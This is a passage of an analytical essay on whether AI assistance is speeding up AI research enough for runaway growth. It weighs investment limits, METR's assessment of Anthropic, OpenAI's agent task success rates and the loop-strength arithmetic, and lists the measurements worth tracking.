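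Investors fund most of AI companies' spending today, including most of their chip purchases, although the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Companies can therefore buy chips well before customers have paid for them, but the feedback loop could break if investors lost confidence, even while the models were still improving.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that over the past decade better hardware raised effective computing power by about 1.5-fold a year, growing investment by 2.5-fold, and more efficient algorithms by 3-fold. Together, these multiply to about 11-fold a year. If investment stayed level, the total would fall to 4.5-fold. It would fall further if algorithms improve more slowly when training runs stop growing, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

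Investment cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion this year would spend nearly $1 trillion five years from now. To pay for that, AI would have to make the rest of the economy much more productive, and there is little evidence of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Users may also keep much of the benefit, since they seem to value chatbots at far more than they pay.

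A company with enough money to buy chips may still have nowhere to put them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Chip makers also need years to build new factories. The financial loop is therefore likely to be much slower than the software loop, although it could supply the computing power that the software loop lacks.

### What is new about AI

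An AI company can copy a trained AI researcher at almost no cost and pass on what one copy learns to all the others. By contrast, a toolmaker's skilled workers were hard to replace, and a robot maker has to build every robot. Chips still limit how many copies of the AI researcher can run at once, but more efficient software can double that number without more chips.

More copies of an AI may not bring much more progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and the returns to spending on them diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they show only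 that copying can reach its limits early.

Ord notes that AI systems could do research to make themselves more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and counting copies also leaves out the gain in intelligence. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Economic estimates of σ mostly describe what happens when firms hire more workers of the same kind, so they are a poor guide to the effect of smarter or faster workers.

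AI would also be automating invention itself. Unlike earlier machines, AI researchers could work on whatever was holding them up, for instance by designing smaller experiments. Forethought observes that labor and capital seem easier to substitute for each other over the long run than the short run, perhaps because people invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks. They might also need only one approach to succeed, such as learning more from small experiments or building better tools around finished models, whereas in a weak-link model every essential task has to keep up.

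History suggests some caution, because human inventors have always worked on bottlenecks too, and American income per person still grew by only about 2 percent a year. Chip designers automated layout, which had once taken a great deal of skill, but then checking and software held them up instead. Researchers also need some information that they can't invent. They have to test a training method to learn whether it works, and customers may not know what they want until somebody offers it to them.

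Forethought thinks σ for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed of progress that it finds implausibly low. If σ were 0.7, one estimate for American factories, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only five- or sixfold on today's chips. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. It bases these odds largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help, and concedes that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling.

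## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

Most estimates of how strongly AI speeds up AI research have relied on public data and judgment. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures about their own research teams, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. Some of the figures are counts of code, some are researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work, and a few are measurements of how quickly new models improve. The pace of improvement is the most direct evidence on runaway growth, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI would have to help for that to happen.

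### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much help that is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Across models, doubling the training computation adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They also take r to be 1, so each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. To keep a steady pace, those 4.5 points must therefore double the productivity of research:

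ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15

Growth runs away only if each point adds more than about 15 percent.

To estimate the actual gain, they looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave researchers no speedup at the start, because studies from that time were inconclusive. For the end they used a fourfold speedup, which Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The gain per point is then

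ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

At 9 percent, one doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before. Reaching the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold speedup over the same 16 points.

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The twofold speedup is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The third row assumes that progress rises with researchers' work raised to the power of 0.55, an exponent from a model discussed below.

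| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold speedup of all research | 9% | 15% |
| Twofold speedup of all research | 4% | 15% |
| Fourfold speedup of researchers, but not of experiments | 5% | 15% |
| Fourfold speedup of all research, with r at 2.1 | 9% | 7% |

Only the last row, which uses Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold yearly efficiency gains, crosses the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points hides any recent increase.

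They also suggest estimating the gain per point of capability from spending. Older research implies that one point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the gain per point equals that percentage times the share of the budget that pays for running AI researchers. A gain of 15 percent per point would therefore require spending at least half the budget on running them.

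No company publishes that share, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) allows a rough estimate. In October the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If a researcher costs the same amount and experiments cost twice as much as staff, AI use would be a quarter of the budget and the gain per point would be 4 to 8 percent. That is again below the threshold, although spending on AI help is growing quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

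### How much faster researchers work

The fourfold speedup may be far too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything at four times the normal speed, including thinking and attending meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely and gives a guess of about 1.55 times instead.

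Controlled trials should be more reliable than surveys. In early 2025 METR compared how long experienced open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI, and found that AI slowed them down. Newer data in METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) suggest that AI now speeds developers up. But the trial has become harder to interpret, because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI. If they withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understates the benefit.

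Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic used one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, for other reasons, that the model posed very little risk of this kind.

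Counts of code are more objective, but they measure an input to research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an October securities filing, it put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two counts are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nobody has reported a rise close to that in the pace of research over the same period.

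Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined how much the eightfold increase in code might speed up research. If coding once took half of researchers' time and the rest of their work could not go faster, even instantaneous coding could at most double useful research output. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers found ways around this limit or that much of the extra code added little. Kwa thinks it is plausible that researchers have sped up substantially, but others at METR disagree with his analysis.

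### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team studied test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on staffing and training computation, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

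The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A model could improve twice as fast on those tasks without improving any faster at choosing research questions.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. The finding deserves more weight than a company's own claim,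 but less than a study whose data other researchers could examine.

Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

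That threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The announcement is partly a forecast, because Anthropic did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models.

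### Other explanations for the doubling

METR ruled out training computation as the cause, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong reason to give them more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

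Labor alone would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If computing also doubled, doubling labor would be enough, and labor would account for only 55 percent of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent makes AI responsible for about 44 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli himself concludes that AI's share is below half. He infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, so he gives a reason the 80 percent could be too high but does not establish that it is.

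The doubling might also have little to do with AI research assistants. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around then and linked it to the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's trend breaks in late 2025 rather than in 2024, with roughly steady progress before and after. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method on a large scale a year later.

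This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025, but not its view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that only the public models are consistent with a single step. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so it is weak evidence that the pace is still rising.

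An industry can also seem to accelerate when a faster-growing company overtakes the leader. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company has $10 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

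### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in its October filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, it estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who led a project.

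The difference between 90 and 26 percent suggests that writing code is now a small part of what people contribute. The share f in the equations for runaway growth depends on how much additional AI labor would help, so neither percentage is f. Once AI writes nearly all the code, more AI labor adds little through coding.

AI is also improving at choosing what to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers during AI research projects. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. The test doesn't show whether this result carries over to larger decisions, such as which idea deserves a major training run. If it does, AI could ease one of the main human bottlenecks.

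### Uneven results at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents did three days' work for every day its researchers worked. Together, they would supply four times as much labor as the researchers alone. Tadepalli's formula gives about 2.1 times the progress, assuming that research computing is at its usual level and that an agent's day of work is worth as much as a researcher's.

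OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than either. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The November report measured how often agents finished researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from an estimated 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But success varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users.

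Suppose a project needs 100 hours of monitoring and 100 hours of coding, and that failed attempts take no time. Agents would leave people with 21 hours of monitoring and 75 hours of coding, so the project would finish about 2.1 times as fast. Perfect monitoring by agents would raise the speedup only to 2.7 times, while raising their success rate on coding to 79 percent would raise it to nearly five times. The weaker area matters most, as it did in chip design, where checking held up projects after software had taken over layout.

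Design software improved through separate programs for each step, whereas one general model can get better at many kinds of research at once. OpenAI's overall success rate doubled in seven months, which is some evidence of this. An important weakness of this measure is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents. They may try harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide progress, or learn to avoid tasks agents fail at, which would exaggerate it.

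### Why a doubled pace is not runaway growth

Steady exponential progress appears as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the line's slope doubles once, progress is exponential at a faster rate, but that rate doesn't keep rising. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing.

A loop too weak to run away can still double the pace. Let s be the strength of the research loop, found by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. If r is 1 and outside inputs keep growing at their usual rates, progress eventually settles at

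1 / (1 − s)

times the pace it would have without AI help.

| Strength of the loop (s) | Pace while outside inputs keep growing | What happens if they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | progress slows |
| 0.5 | 2 times | progress slows |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times | progress slows |
| 0.8 | 5 times | progress slows |
| 1 | keeps rising | progress stays steady |
| above 1 | keeps rising | progress accelerates |

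Cunningham and colleagues' gain of 9 percent per point corresponds to a strength of about 0.56, which would multiply the pace by 2.3. A loop well below the threshold could therefore produce the doubling that METR estimates. METR's full range, 1.1 to 2.9 times, corresponds to strengths between 0.09 and 0.66. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the inputs are weak. Their agreement also doesn't rule out a stronger loop, since a loop that had just crossed the threshold would pass through a doubled pace as it sped up.

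Cotra interprets the doubling more dramatically. Researchers improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress, so she estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also reaches harder problems sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. She estimates that the necessary speedup is about tenfold today, and notes that some Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold from internal models.

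Cotra writes that if the speedup keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. There is also reason for caution because progress needs more and more AI help as problems get harder. If a tenfold speedup stopped growing, it would produce a temporary burst of progress that then faded. The doubled pace can last only if AI's contribution keeps growing, and the pace can keep rising only if that contribution grows even faster.

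### Which figures to watch

Several published series could help to distinguish a temporary spurt from sustained acceleration.

| Series | Sign of a spurt | Sign of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, by company | The yearly gain levels off or falls | The yearly gain keeps rising at the same company |
| METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time | The doubling time stops shrinking | The doubling time keeps shrinking |
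| OpenAI's success rates by type of task | The weakest types stay far behind | The weakest types catch up |
| Epoch AI's estimates of company spending on computing | Progress speeds up only when spending does | Progress speeds up without faster growth in spending |

The index should be tracked separately for each company, because a change in which company leads can look like an acceleration. OpenAI now publishes its own version, so the two leading companies can be compared.

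It may take more than a year to tell whether progress is accelerating. Suppose a company's models now gain 10 points every six months. If the pace holds, they gain 20 points in a year. If the pace rises by a quarter every six months, they gain 22.5, and a single model release could erase that difference. Over two years, they gain 40 points at the steady pace and about 58 at the rising one.

The tests are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Companies keep their strongest models private, so outsiders could mistake a slowdown in public releases for a slowdown in research.

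Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share without revealing their methods. The most useful would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, and how the company divides research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. With those figures, outsiders could replace the assumed r of 1 with a measured value. They could also tell whether progress was speeding up because AI was contributing more or because the company was buying more chips.
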